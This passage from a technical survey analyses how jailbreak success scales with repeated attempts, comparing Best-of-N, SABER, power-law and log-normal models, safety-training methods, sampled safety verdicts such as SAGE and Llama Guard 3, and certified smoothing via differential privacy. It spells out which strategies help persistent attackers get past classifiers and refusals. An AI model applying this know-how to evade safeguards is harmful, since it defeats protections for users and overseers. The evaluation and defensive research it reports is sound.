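| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% | 1% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 78% | 1% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 93% | 1% |

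The middle column uses the exact formula. The power law gives almost the same answer at 10,000 attempts. At 100 attempts, it gives 29% instead of 42%, because v is large compared with N. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with N + v + (u − 1)/2, which brings the estimate back to 42%. They find that common attacks usually have u below 1 and v below 2. In that range, the plain power law is accurate to within about one percentage point from 20 attempts onward.

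SABER estimates u from a small number of attempts on each request. It uses the number of successes on each request, and allows for the fact that three successes in 100 attempts don't prove that p is exactly 3%. If N₀ is the number of attempts already made, the best-performing version then extrapolates from the measured success at that point:

unbroken share at N = (unbroken share at N₀) × (N₀ / N)^u

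Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract (1.25 in the introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. When two attacks have different values of u, which one is more successful can also change as attempts accumulate. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, Best-of-N's random variations did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM at one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A safety test with one attempt per request would therefore have given the wrong ranking for an attacker who can make fifteen.

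Feng and colleagues present their result as confirming the earlier formula, with b equal to u. The two formulas nearly agree when attack success is close to 100%, because −ln(ASR) is then almost equal to the unbroken share, but they differ at lower success rates. Claude's figures of 41% and 78% give an exponent of 0.28 in the formula that uses −ln(ASR) and 0.21 in the one that uses the unbroken share.

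A Beta distribution also assumes that p is above zero for every request, so enough attempts will break all of them. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request. No finite test can confirm this, because after 10,000 failures on a request, p could still be either 0 or 0.0001%. If a model never complied with a tenth of requests, its curve would level off at 90%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a curve that levels off, a saturating exponential, to four kinds of attack, but it measures the attacker's computing resources rather than the number of attempts.

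### Does the curve become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the type of curve. They consider the hardest requests. Let p_min be the lowest value that p approaches across all possible requests. If p_min is zero, some requests come arbitrarily close to never working, and the unbroken share falls as a power law, as it does in SABER. If p_min is above zero, even the hardest request has some chance of breaking on each attempt, and the unbroken share becomes

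C N^(−ν) × (1 − p_min)^N

for large N, where C and ν are constants. The last factor is exponential in N. With p_min = 0.1%, it barely matters at 100 attempts, where it equals 0.90. At 10,000 attempts it equals 0.00005, and practically no request survives.

In experiments on open models from the Llama and OLMo families, the success of repeated plain requests followed a power law in the number of attempts. Adding attack strings from methods such as GCG made success on weaker models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, rise faster than any power law. A stronger OpenAI model, listed in the paper as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even with attack strings. The paper concludes that the type of curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

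They also built a toy model, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which possible answers form clusters and some clusters count as unsafe. An attack string makes the unsafe clusters more likely. If its effect is weak, some prompts stay almost perfectly safe, but if it is strong, every prompt has a minimum chance of failure. The toy model reproduces both types of curve, but its answers are strings of binary digits, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible.

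*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the exponential, based on the limited number of requests that researchers test. With 400 requests, the unbroken share is the average of 400 curves of the form (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt breaks a given request. Once N is large enough to break nearly all of them, the average depends almost entirely on the hardest request and so decays exponentially. This would happen even if the unbroken share of all possible requests followed a different law at every N.

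Biroli checked this by attacking open models up to 10,000 times on each of 400 requests and then examining random subsets of the requests. The results for each subset followed a common curve until the hardest request in it dominated. This break came later in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on the size of the test set. Biroli's explanation could also account for the contrast that Halder and colleagues observed, because a stronger attack raises p for the hardest request, which makes the break come early enough to fall within the range they measured. Researchers would need to test many more requests to tell the two explanations apart, since more attempts on the same requests only reveal more of the final exponential.

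A faulty judge could also produce an exponential, because its false alarms give every request an apparent p above zero and accumulate over many attempts. Biroli's main judge was a small safety classifier called Granite Guardian, and a human audit confirmed only 14% of its flags on one model. The audit confirmed 79% of the flags from HarmBench's own classifier. When Biroli repeated the analysis with that classifier's stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken. Halder and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model, as their judge.

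Biroli also rejects the fixed power law. In a power law, the exponent is the same at every N, but the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli explains the rise by replacing the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the number of requests that have not yet succeeded falls faster as N grows. The exponent increases roughly in proportion to ln N, and more slowly when requests differ widely in difficulty. This slower increase could be why a fixed power law fitted Hughes and colleagues' data well over the range they tested.

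The log-normal model extrapolated better than SABER's Beta distribution in Biroli's experiments. Fitted to at most 100 variations per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two versions of the open model Qwen 2.5. The Beta distribution was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly varied the prompt by adding noise to the model's internal representation of it, which an outside attacker can't do. A smaller check that altered characters instead gave the same structure. The choice of curve matters less than the quality of the judge when forecasting a tenfold increase in attempts, but Biroli's results favor the log-normal for a hundredfold increase.

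This dispute doesn't affect an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request. That request has a single average chance of success per attempt, p, so if each attempt uses a fresh variation, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The power laws describe averages over many requests.

### Splitting attempts between variations and completions

Biroli's model also distinguishes the two ways of trying again. Suppose an attacker makes V variations of a request and collects M answers, or completions, to each, for a total of N = V × M attempts. (Biroli writes N for the number of variations alone.) The attack fails on a request only if all M completions fail for all V variations. For one request, the chance of this is

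[average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^V

and the attack's overall failure rate is the average of this quantity over requests.

In this formula p belongs to one variation of one request. Biroli assumes that

p = e^(−B − h/T)

where B is a barrier that depends only on the request, h is an extra barrier that changes with each variation, and T is the temperature. The value is capped at 1. The picture comes from chemistry, where a molecule needs a random burst of thermal energy to cross a barrier and react. B follows a bell curve across requests. For each request, h is usually small and occasionally large, following an exponential distribution whose average also differs from request to request. Five numbers describe the whole system: the average and spread of B, the average and spread of a request's susceptibility to variations, and the correlation between the two.

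The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with safety training has an average B of 2.14, which means that even the best possible variation of a typical request works only about 12% of the time. Averaged over variations, the typical request has a p of about 1.2%. The same model without safety training had almost no barrier.

To see why the split matters, take a request for which one variation in 100 works 30% of the time and the others never work. An attacker makes 300 attempts:

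- With 300 variations and one completion each, the chance of success is 59%.
- With 100 variations and three completions each, it is 48%.
- With three variations and 100 completions each, it is 3%, because the attacker will probably never draw the variation that works.

For the same number of attempts, trying new variations of a prompt is always at least as effective as repeating one. Repeating a prompt is worthwhile only if another completion costs less than a new variation, for instance because the provider charges less for processing the same prompt again. Biroli finds that even then the benefit fades after the first several completions. A defender who tests a model by resampling fixed prompts will therefore tend to underestimate the success rate of an attacker who varies them.

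Biroli also tested the model's prediction about temperature. In the model, temperature affects the h part of the barrier but not B, so lowering the temperature should weaken the attack less than if it affected the whole barrier. With B estimated at temperature 1, the model predicted success at four other temperatures with one-eighth to one-quarter the error of a version in which temperature affected both parts.

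### What safety training does to the curve

Safety training can lower the attack-success curve by making every request harder to break, or flatten it so that extra attempts help the attacker less. Hughes and colleagues found signs of both in a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. Best-of-N broke 52% of requests on that model, compared with 94% on the similar but not identical Llama 3.1 8B. The order in which requests broke was also less similar than usual to the order on other models, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, so the training had apparently changed which requests were hard as well as how hard they were on average.

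*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) builds on the finding that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction, or pattern of numbers, in the model's internal activations. Jailbreaks that suppress this pattern can switch refusal off. The paper's training method finds the direction, deletes it during training, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It then finds the new direction on which refusal depends, deletes both, and repeats the process ten times. The model should then have several independent ways to refuse. After Coalson and Hong trained Llama 3 8B this way and deleted all ten directions, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%.

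They then ran Best-of-N with up to 7,200 attempts per request on two models:

| Model | Success within 1,200 | Success within 7,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 91.4% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B, fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 73.9% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B, fail-closed | 7.5% | 12% |

The training clearly lowered the curve, and it also seems to have flattened it by making most requests very hard to break while leaving a few exposed. If it had only divided every request's p by the same factor, the curve would have shifted to the right without changing shape, and the attacker would need that many times more attempts to reach any given success rate. A Beta distribution fitted to the original Llama 2 figures, and shifted to match the 8.4% at 1,200 attempts, would reach about 34% at 7,200. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 25%. The measured rates were well below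 these, at 14% for Llama 2 and 12% for Gemma.

The evidence for flattening is weaker than it looks in the table. All the final rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used 50 requests. A rate of 14% would then be seven successful requests. If a couple more or a couple fewer had succeeded at 1,200 attempts, the prediction would change considerably.

Another method, DeepRefusal, lowered attack success on Gemma but did little to slow its growth as attempts increased. It randomly removes a single refusal direction during training. Best-of-N broke only 1.3% of requests within 1,200 attempts against DeepRefusal, compared with 7.5% against the fail-closed model. But success grew about sixfold, to 8%, as attempts grew sixfold to 7,200. DeepRefusal was still ahead at that point, by the equivalent of two requests out of 50, though its relative lead had narrowed. On Llama 2, it let through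 24% of requests, compared with 14% for fail-closed training.

Both methods also make models refuse harmless requests more often. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fail-closed training cut Llama 2's compliance from 72% to 46% and Gemma's from 98% to 88%. DeepRefusal cut Llama 2's to 60% and Gemma's to 34%.

Biroli's model suggests that flattening the curve is worth some loss of robustness at low N. For the same typical barrier, a wider spread of difficulty makes a language model easier to break with a few attempts and harder to break completely with many. The value of this trade depends on which requests have the highest barriers. A defender gains little if the language model never produces insults but eventually explains how to make a weapon. None of these curves weights requests by the harm they could do.

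## Does the defense's own randomness help a persistent attacker?

A defense's randomness usually helps an attacker who can resubmit a failed prompt, because the defense draws new noise or a new verdict for each query, giving the same prompt another chance to succeed. If the outcome were fixed for each prompt, the attacker would have to change the prompt to get another chance. But randomness can also protect a system by making it harder for an attacker who improves an input step by step to tell which steps helped.

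### Resubmitting the same input

Lucas and colleagues worked out the "Nag Factor" for image classifiers, where an attacker submits the same image repeatedly and succeeds if the classifier mislabels it once. If the classifier draws fresh noise for each query and labels the image correctly with probability p_correct, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability p_correct^N. Its accuracy against this attacker over a set of test images is the average of p_correct^N, which falls as N grows unless every p_correct is 0 or 1.

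The defender can instead reuse the same noise for every query by resetting the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values. Resubmitting an image then always returns the same label, so accuracy stays at its one-query level. Averaged over possible seeds, that level equals the average of p_correct.

If a classifier always gets 80 of 100 images right and gets each of the other 20 right 90% of the time, its accuracy on a single query is about 98%, whether the noise is fresh or comes from a fixed seed. After 50 submissions with fresh noise, each of the 20 uncertain images has only a 0.5% chance of having been classified correctly every time, so accuracy falls to about 80%. With a fixed seed, accuracy stays near 98%, but about two images are wrong permanently. The paper's claim that a fixed seed is at least as good for each individual image isn't quite right, because a fixed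 seed is worse for those two images and better only on average.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of n copies to estimate each image's chance of a correct vote. Under repeated submission, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with a fixed seed at every n they tried, including n = 100, the number used in the original work on smoothing. A larger vote varies less, so accuracy falls more slowly, but the vote can still flip on an image whose copies split almost evenly between the right label and a wrong one.

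### Noise against an attacker who optimizes

An attacker who can see a classifier's weights can use its gradients to build a misleading image. Against such attackers, Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing did no better with fresh noise than with fixed noise once each vote used about five noisy copies of the image. A second defense also did equally well with either kind.

The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Under attack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and alternating among three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that 67% is about three-quarters of 88%, and conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. But fixing the seed nearly tripled the attack's success rate, from 12% to 33%.

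Later work attributes more of this kind of defense's robustness to randomness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the exact noise values the defense would use. They tested one version of DiffPure that draws noise when corrupting the image and again when reconstructing it, and another that draws noise only when corrupting it. Both lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew all the noise, but the first version kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the noise from the corruption stage.

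This could explain why DiffPure still reached 67% in the earlier test. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure and reset the seed for it, so the reconstruction stage may still have varied.

Liu and colleagues attribute the protection to the attacker not knowing which noise the defense will draw. The attacker can average the gradient over many possible draws, but the direction that is best on average isn't the best one for the draw the defense uses. Averaging over ten draws instead of one still helped the attacker, lowering DiffPure's accuracy from 69% to 56%.

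Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, divide measured robustness into the part that remains when the attacker knows the noise and the part that exists only because the attacker prepared for different noise than the defense used. Published estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% in the original paper to about 46% under better attacks, and to 16.8% when Liu and colleagues revealed the noise to the attacker, which suggests that the second part is large.

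The robustness that remains when the noise is held fixed comes from compression. In that setting, the diffusion model shrank a small neighborhood of images to about a quarter of its radius, which also shrinks the differences an attacker can introduce. With fresh noise, the outputs spread over more than three times the original radius.

These results are compatible with the Nag Factor because they concern a different stage of the attack. Unknown noise makes it harder to construct a good input. Once the attacker has an input that works occasionally, they can resubmit it until it works, because each query draws fresh noise. Many jailbreak attackers need only this resubmission stage, since they collect prompts or vary them at random and never use a gradient.

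### Sampled safety verdicts

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a language model's defense weakens when an attacker can resample its safety verdict. They put 100 harmful requests into a fixed disguised form and sent each resulting prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, the responses to the same prompt differed because the model sampled its output. At temperature 0 they hardly differed, so 100 attempts gave the attacker little more chance of success than one.

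Lowering the temperature also makes the model's answers less varied, which would reduce the number of broken requests even without a defense. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison on undefended models and calculated a net effect, which is the percentage fall in broken requests with a defense minus the percentage fall without one. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, broken requests fell from 96 to 83, or 14%, without a defense. They fell from 59 to 16, or 73%, with SAGE, in which the protected model assesses the request and answers it in the same text. The net effect is 59 percentage points.

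The table lists the number of requests broken at temperature 1, then at temperature 0, with 95% intervals for the net effects. SelfDefend, the comparison, uses the verdict of a separate model that always runs at temperature 0.

| Model | Undefended | SAGE | SelfDefend | Net effect, SAGE | Net effect, SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 | +59 (44 to 73) | +25 (5 to 44) |
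| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 | +76 (68 to 85) | −5 (−18 to 18) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 | +82 (64 to 93) | +8 (−7 to 24) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 | +29 (3 to 52) | +2 (−24 to 26) |

SAGE's net effect exceeded SelfDefend's by 34 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 81 on Gemma and 74 on Qwen, and all three intervals exclude zero. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gap was 27 points, but its interval runs from −7 to 60, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference there.

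Part of this contrast follows from the design, since changing the protected model's temperature can't change a verdict that comes from another model. The size of the effect comes from the experiment, where SAGE's net effect was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large as the fall in the undefended model.

However, the net effect doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict. Undefended models complied with about half of all attempts, so even one attempt per request broke most requests. A defense with no sampled verdict that lowered each attempt's chance of success to 3% on every request would also produce a large net effect, because a single attempt would break 3% of requests and a hundred attempts about 95%. SAGE's results show that its failures depend on repeated sampling, but not how much of that dependence comes from the verdict and how much from the answer. Zhang and colleagues concede something similar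 when they describe the figure as a sensitivity to temperature.

They also tested LLM Self Defense, in which the protected model checks its finished answer in a second call. Its net effects were 38, 23 and 8 points on the three smaller models, well below SAGE's. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is generating the check and the answer together. This is plausible, though the two defenses also differ in what they check.

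A fixed verdict doesn't make a defense stronger overall. At temperature 1, SAGE let fewer requests through than SelfDefend on both Gemma and Qwen. Repeating requests helped the attacker less against SelfDefend, but SelfDefend had already let more through.

### Fewer successful attempts, similar numbers of broken requests

Repeated attempts can weaken one defense much more than another. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and the Llama Guard 3 classifier stopped 95.6%. With one attempt per request, the attacker would break 0.2 requests on average under SAGE and 4.4 under the classifier. With a hundred attempts per request, the attacker broke 12 under SAGE and 10 under the classifier, which is about fifty times as many for SAGE and little more than twice as many for the classifier.

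SAGE's count of 12 is especially uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a similar SAGE test on Gemma with another seed, the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8, although the success rate per attempt barely changed. So few attempts succeed that the number of different requests they break depends heavily on luck.

The classifier's verdicts rarely changed across repeated attempts with the same prompt. In a test that tried one fixed prompt 100 times for each request, the classifier let every attempt through for 10 requests and blocked every attempt for 86. Only four requests got mixed verdicts.

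SemanticSmooth, the defense by Ji and colleagues that paraphrases a prompt and takes a vote, gives a clearer example of protection that repetition wears away. Zhang and colleagues ran it with five paraphrases per query:

| Model | Successful attempts, undefended → defended | Broken requests, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% → 32.6% | 95 → 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% → 33.1% | 96 → 92 |
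| Gemma 2 9B | 51.7% → 2.8% | 97 → 54 |

The defense cut successful attempts by a third on Llama and Qwen, but the number of requests broken at least once fell by only two on Llama and four on Qwen. A test with one attempt per request would therefore show a substantial improvement, even though the defense would barely hinder an attacker with 100 attempts. It protected more requests on Llama against Best-of-N's random character changes, reducing the number broken from 89 to 67.

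These figures probably overstate how well SemanticSmooth works. Its internal judge read each answer alongside the original harmful request, but a real defender would have only the disguised version. Zhang and colleagues disclose this deviation but didn't rerun the tests. The defense stopped few requests on Llama and Qwen even with the extra information, which strengthens that finding, but the deviation makes the better result on Gemma hard to interpret.

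### A separate, fixed verdict

Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic call. They measured only how this affects attacks, not how much delay and computation it would add or how many harmless requests it would block.

A smaller repair kept SAGE's analysis but required the model to end with an explicit verdict. This weakened the defense on all four models, although it had been predicted to strengthen it. On Qwen, the number of broken requests rose from 22 to 86.

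Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make verdicts completely consistent. In *The Instability of Safety*, models' refusal decisions flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A defender could deal with the remaining variation by storing and reusing the first verdict on each prompt, but a wrong verdict would then persist.

The larger problem is that an attacker can reword the prompt. The defense evaluates each version separately, so the attacker can search for one that passes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing one fixed disguised prompt per request with 100 reworded versions of it. Against Llama Guard 3, rewording raised the number of broken requests from 13 to 57, a difference of 44 with a 95% interval of 34 to 54. Against SAGE, it raised the number from 67 to 74, which chance could explain. Llama Guard 3 resisted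 repetition much better than SAGE, but lost most of that advantage when the wording varied.

An attacker who can try many variations can succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. Only 2.6% of Best-of-N's character variations got past Llama Guard 3, but at least one got past it for 53 of the 100 requests. The protected model then refused most of the variations that reached it, and the attacker obtained harmful answers to 16 requests.

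A defender might try to reduce these variations to one standard form before screening them. Zhang and colleagues converted prompts to lower case, standardized their characters and removed extra spaces, but all 100 variations of each request remained distinct because these steps don't unscramble letters inside words.

Classifiers are sensitive to different changes, so the number of different wordings isn't a reliable measure of the threat. Another classifier, WildGuard, let through at least one character variation for 93 requests and at least one paraphrase for 67. For Llama Guard 3, the counts were 53 and 86. A defender can easily run this test before choosing a classifier, since it requires neither the protected model nor a judge of its answers.

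Combining a classifier with SAGE might help, because they fail in different ways. The classifier stopped most of the fixed disguised prompts that got past SAGE, and character variations got only three requests past SAGE. But prompts that were both disguised and reworded got many requests past each defense, and nobody has yet tested the combination against them.

### Noise seeded by the input

A defender can compute the noise's seed from the input, so that the same input always gets the same noise. Two papers on image classifiers discuss this choice.

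The defense in *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) is meant to stop an attacker from training a copy of a classifier on the probabilities it returns. It distorts the probabilities without changing the top label. An optional version lets the top label change for a random share of images, so it deliberately returns some wrong labels. Those images are chosen once, from a fixed seed, because an attacker could average away a choice that changed with every query. As a result, an image that gets a wrong label will always get it. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that repetition can't help an attacker against this design, but their attacker queried each image only once, so they didn't test this.

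*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) considers attackers who adjust an image in small steps and watch how the classifier's scores respond. The defense reports one of two altered scores. The first rises and falls with the true score, while the second moves in the opposite direction within each short range, so the attacker can't tell whether a step helped.

In a randomized version, the defense chooses between two scores at random for each query. An attacker can repeat the same image until both scores appear, then use the larger one, which follows the true score, to continue the attack. Fu and colleagues calculate that seeing both scores takes five queries on average when the two are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because the first query shows one score and the other takes two more queries on average to appear. Because of this weakness, Fu and colleagues recommend a deterministic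 version, in which the true score determines the choice. The two versions performed almost identically in their experiments, but none of the attacks repeated queries, so the experiments didn't test this weakness.

The same approach would protect a language model less, because prompts are easy to change. The SmoothLLM vote from the earlier example fails 0.64% of the time, so an attacker facing fresh noise on every attempt needs 157 attempts on average. If the seed depends on the exact prompt, resubmitting the same prompt is useless, but adding a space produces a new seed. The attacker still needs 157 attempts on average, as long as such small changes don't affect the failure rate.

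Seeding the noise also makes a successful prompt more useful to attackers. With fresh noise, a prompt that got through once would fail 99.4% of the time when someone sent it again. With seeded noise, it would get the same favorable noise every time, and anyone could copy it. The model's answers might still vary unless the defender also fixed the randomness in generating them.

If a defender used one seed for all prompts, an attacker couldn't get new noise by adding a space, but might learn the noise. If SmoothLLM always changed the same character positions, for example, an attacker who discovered them could put the attack string elsewhere. Lucas and colleagues note that a known, fixed seed invalidates the certificate for smoothing, which assumes the attacker can't tailor an input to the noise. They left the practical effect of knowing the seed to future work, but the results for DiffPure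 suggest the effect can be large. A defender could make the noise unpredictable by computing each seed from the prompt and a secret key, but then every changed prompt would again get new noise.

### How many copies does a vote need?

A defender who uses a vote can also make each failure rarer by adding copies. If α, the chance that one noisy copy gets a harmless answer, is above one half, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a vote over n copies fails to

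exp(−2n(α − 1/2)²)

The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is at most N times this. To keep the total risk below δ, it is therefore enough to have

n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(α − 1/2)²)

For α = 0.8, a million attempts and a total risk of 1%, the top of the fraction is ln(100,000,000) ≈ 18.42 and the bottom is 0.18. The result is 102.3, so by this formula the defender needs 103 copies. The exact binomial formula gives 68 if a tie counts as harmless.

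The table shows how many copies Hoeffding's inequality requires for a total risk of 1%.

| Attempts (N) | α = 0.55 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 922 | 231 | 26 | 15 |
| 100 | 1,843 | 461 | 52 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 2,764 | 691 | 77 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,685 | 922 | 103 | 58 |

The required number of copies grows with the logarithm of N. At α = 0.8, if an attacker makes ten times as many attempts, the defender needs only about 13 more copies. This is much better for the defender than the usual tradeoff, where dividing the per-attempt success probability by ten only makes the attacker try ten times as often. The union bound doesn't require independent attempts, so the guarantee also covers an attacker who chooses each prompt after seeing the previous answers, provided the noise is fresh for each attempt and every prompt has an α of at least 0.8.

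The defender has to run every copy on every query, including harmless ones, so a vote over 103 copies means running the model 103 times to answer one question. The number of copies needed rises steeply as α approaches one half, and at α = 0.55, defending against a million attempts would require thousands.

When α is below one half, adding copies helps the attacker. If α = 0.4, a single copy gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, a vote over ten copies fails 63% of the time, and a vote over 100 fails 97% of the time. A defender who adds copies without knowing α could make the system less safe.

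With enough copies, the vote on each prompt is nearly deterministic. Prompts with α clearly above one half almost never work, and those with α clearly below it almost always do. An attacker then gains little from repeating a prompt and has to search for one with a lower α, such as a role-play scenario that keeps its meaning when a few characters change.

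## How are smoothing and differential privacy linked?

A vote over many noisy copies makes the outcome for one prompt predictable, but an attacker can edit the prompt. The defender therefore needs a bound on how much an edit can change α, the chance that one noisy copy gets a harmless answer. Differential privacy, the mathematics that protects people's records in a database, provides such bounds and can also certify that a classifier's answer won't change when its input changes slightly.

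### The definition

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes an attack on a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. The attacker asks how many people in the database carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. The difference between the two exact answers reveals whether X has the trait. Adding random noise to each answer hides this difference.

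Two databases are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come only from the procedure's own randomness. ε limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any output, and δ allows a small additional difference. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the factor is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so an output with a 10% chance on one database must have a chance between 6.1% and 16.5% on every neighbor.

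Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, explain the definition as a limit on how well an attacker who sees the output can guess which of two neighboring databases produced it. If the attacker accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the same ε = 0.5 means they will detect a real difference at most 8.2% of the time, so the output is almost useless to them.

Two properties of the definition matter for smoothing. The first, post-processing, means that no calculation on the output can weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. If a function g turns the output into a label, the label is *refuse* exactly when the output is in the set that g maps to *refuse*, and the definition already covers every set of outputs.

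The other property, group privacy, extends the guarantee to inputs that differ in several records. If x and x′ differ in k records, we can turn one into the other by changing one record at a time. When δ = 0, each step changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so k steps change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.5, this factor is 2.7 for two changes and 148 for ten.

### Pixels as database rows

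Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat an image as a database and each pixel as a row. Their defense, PixelDP, uses differential privacy to make predictions robust rather than to protect a secret. A differentially private procedure hides small changes to its input, so those changes can't strongly affect its output distribution, even if an attacker chose them.

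PixelDP adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. The amount of noise depends on the size of the change the defender wants to cover and on how much the calculations before the noise can magnify that change. The remaining layers use only the noisy values, and post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the final scores have the same guarantee as those values. The defender doesn't need to analyze the remaining layers, which is why the method works on large networks.

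The certificate uses the average score over many draws of the noise, so Lecuyer and colleagues had to show that privacy also limits changes in an average. Suppose M returns a score between 0 and b. Its expected value equals the area under the curve that gives, for each threshold t, the chance that the score exceeds t:

E[M(x)] = ∫ P(M(x) > t) dt, from t = 0 to t = b

"The score exceeds t" is a set of outputs, so P(M(x) > t) is at most e^ε × P(M(x′) > t) + δ. Adding this up over all thresholds gives the expected-output bound:

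E[M(x)] ≤ e^ε × E[M(x′)] + bδ

If M returns 1 for one verdict and 0 for the other, its expected value is the probability of the first verdict, and b = 1.

Now let A be the expected score of the leading label on the original input, and B that of the runner-up. An edit can lower the leader's score to (A − δ) / e^ε at worst, and can raise any rival's score to e^ε B + δ at most. The leader is certain to stay ahead if the lower figure for the leader exceeds the upper figure for the rival, which rearranges to PixelDP's robustness condition:

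A > e^(2ε) B + (1 + e^ε) δ

If a defense has two verdicts, refuse and allow, with ε = 0.5 per edit and δ = 0, the leading verdict must be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the other to be certified against one edit. A split of 0.8 to 0.2 meets this condition with a ratio of 4, but a split of 0.7 to 0.3 has a ratio of only 2.33. By group privacy, two edits double ε and raise the required ratio to e² ≈ 7.39, so the leading verdict needs a probability above 0.88.

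An uncertified verdict may still be safe. The condition assumes that the leader's probability falls as far as possible while the rival's rises as far as possible, but both can't happen at once when the two probabilities add up to 1. In the 0.7 to 0.3 case, one edit can raise the less likely verdict to at most 0.3 × 1.65 ≈ 0.495, so the majority holds. With only two verdicts, the majority holds as long as the minority's probability multiplied by e^(kε) stays below one half. The table compares the two requirements.

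| Edits | Leading verdict must exceed (PixelDP's condition) | Leading verdict must exceed (two-verdict bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

Nobody can calculate the expected scores of a large network exactly, so PixelDP estimates them from repeated runs with fresh noise. It then applies the condition to the low end of the confidence interval for the top class's score and the high end of the interval for the runner-up's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PixelDP correctly classified 60% of test images with a certificate against changes of size 0.1. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

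### The Gaussian radius

The size of a change here is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from 0 to 1, or to shift 100 values by 0.1 each.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest distance that anyone can certify when the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If the leading class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within the radius

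R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the center of the bell curve. If p_A = 0.99, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16.

The proof finds the classifier whose probability for the leading class falls most under a given change, among all those that give that class probability p_A on the original image. This classifier divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the leading class's probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, that is 63% at a distance of 1 and 50% at 1.16. Since such a classifier exists, no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier in use.

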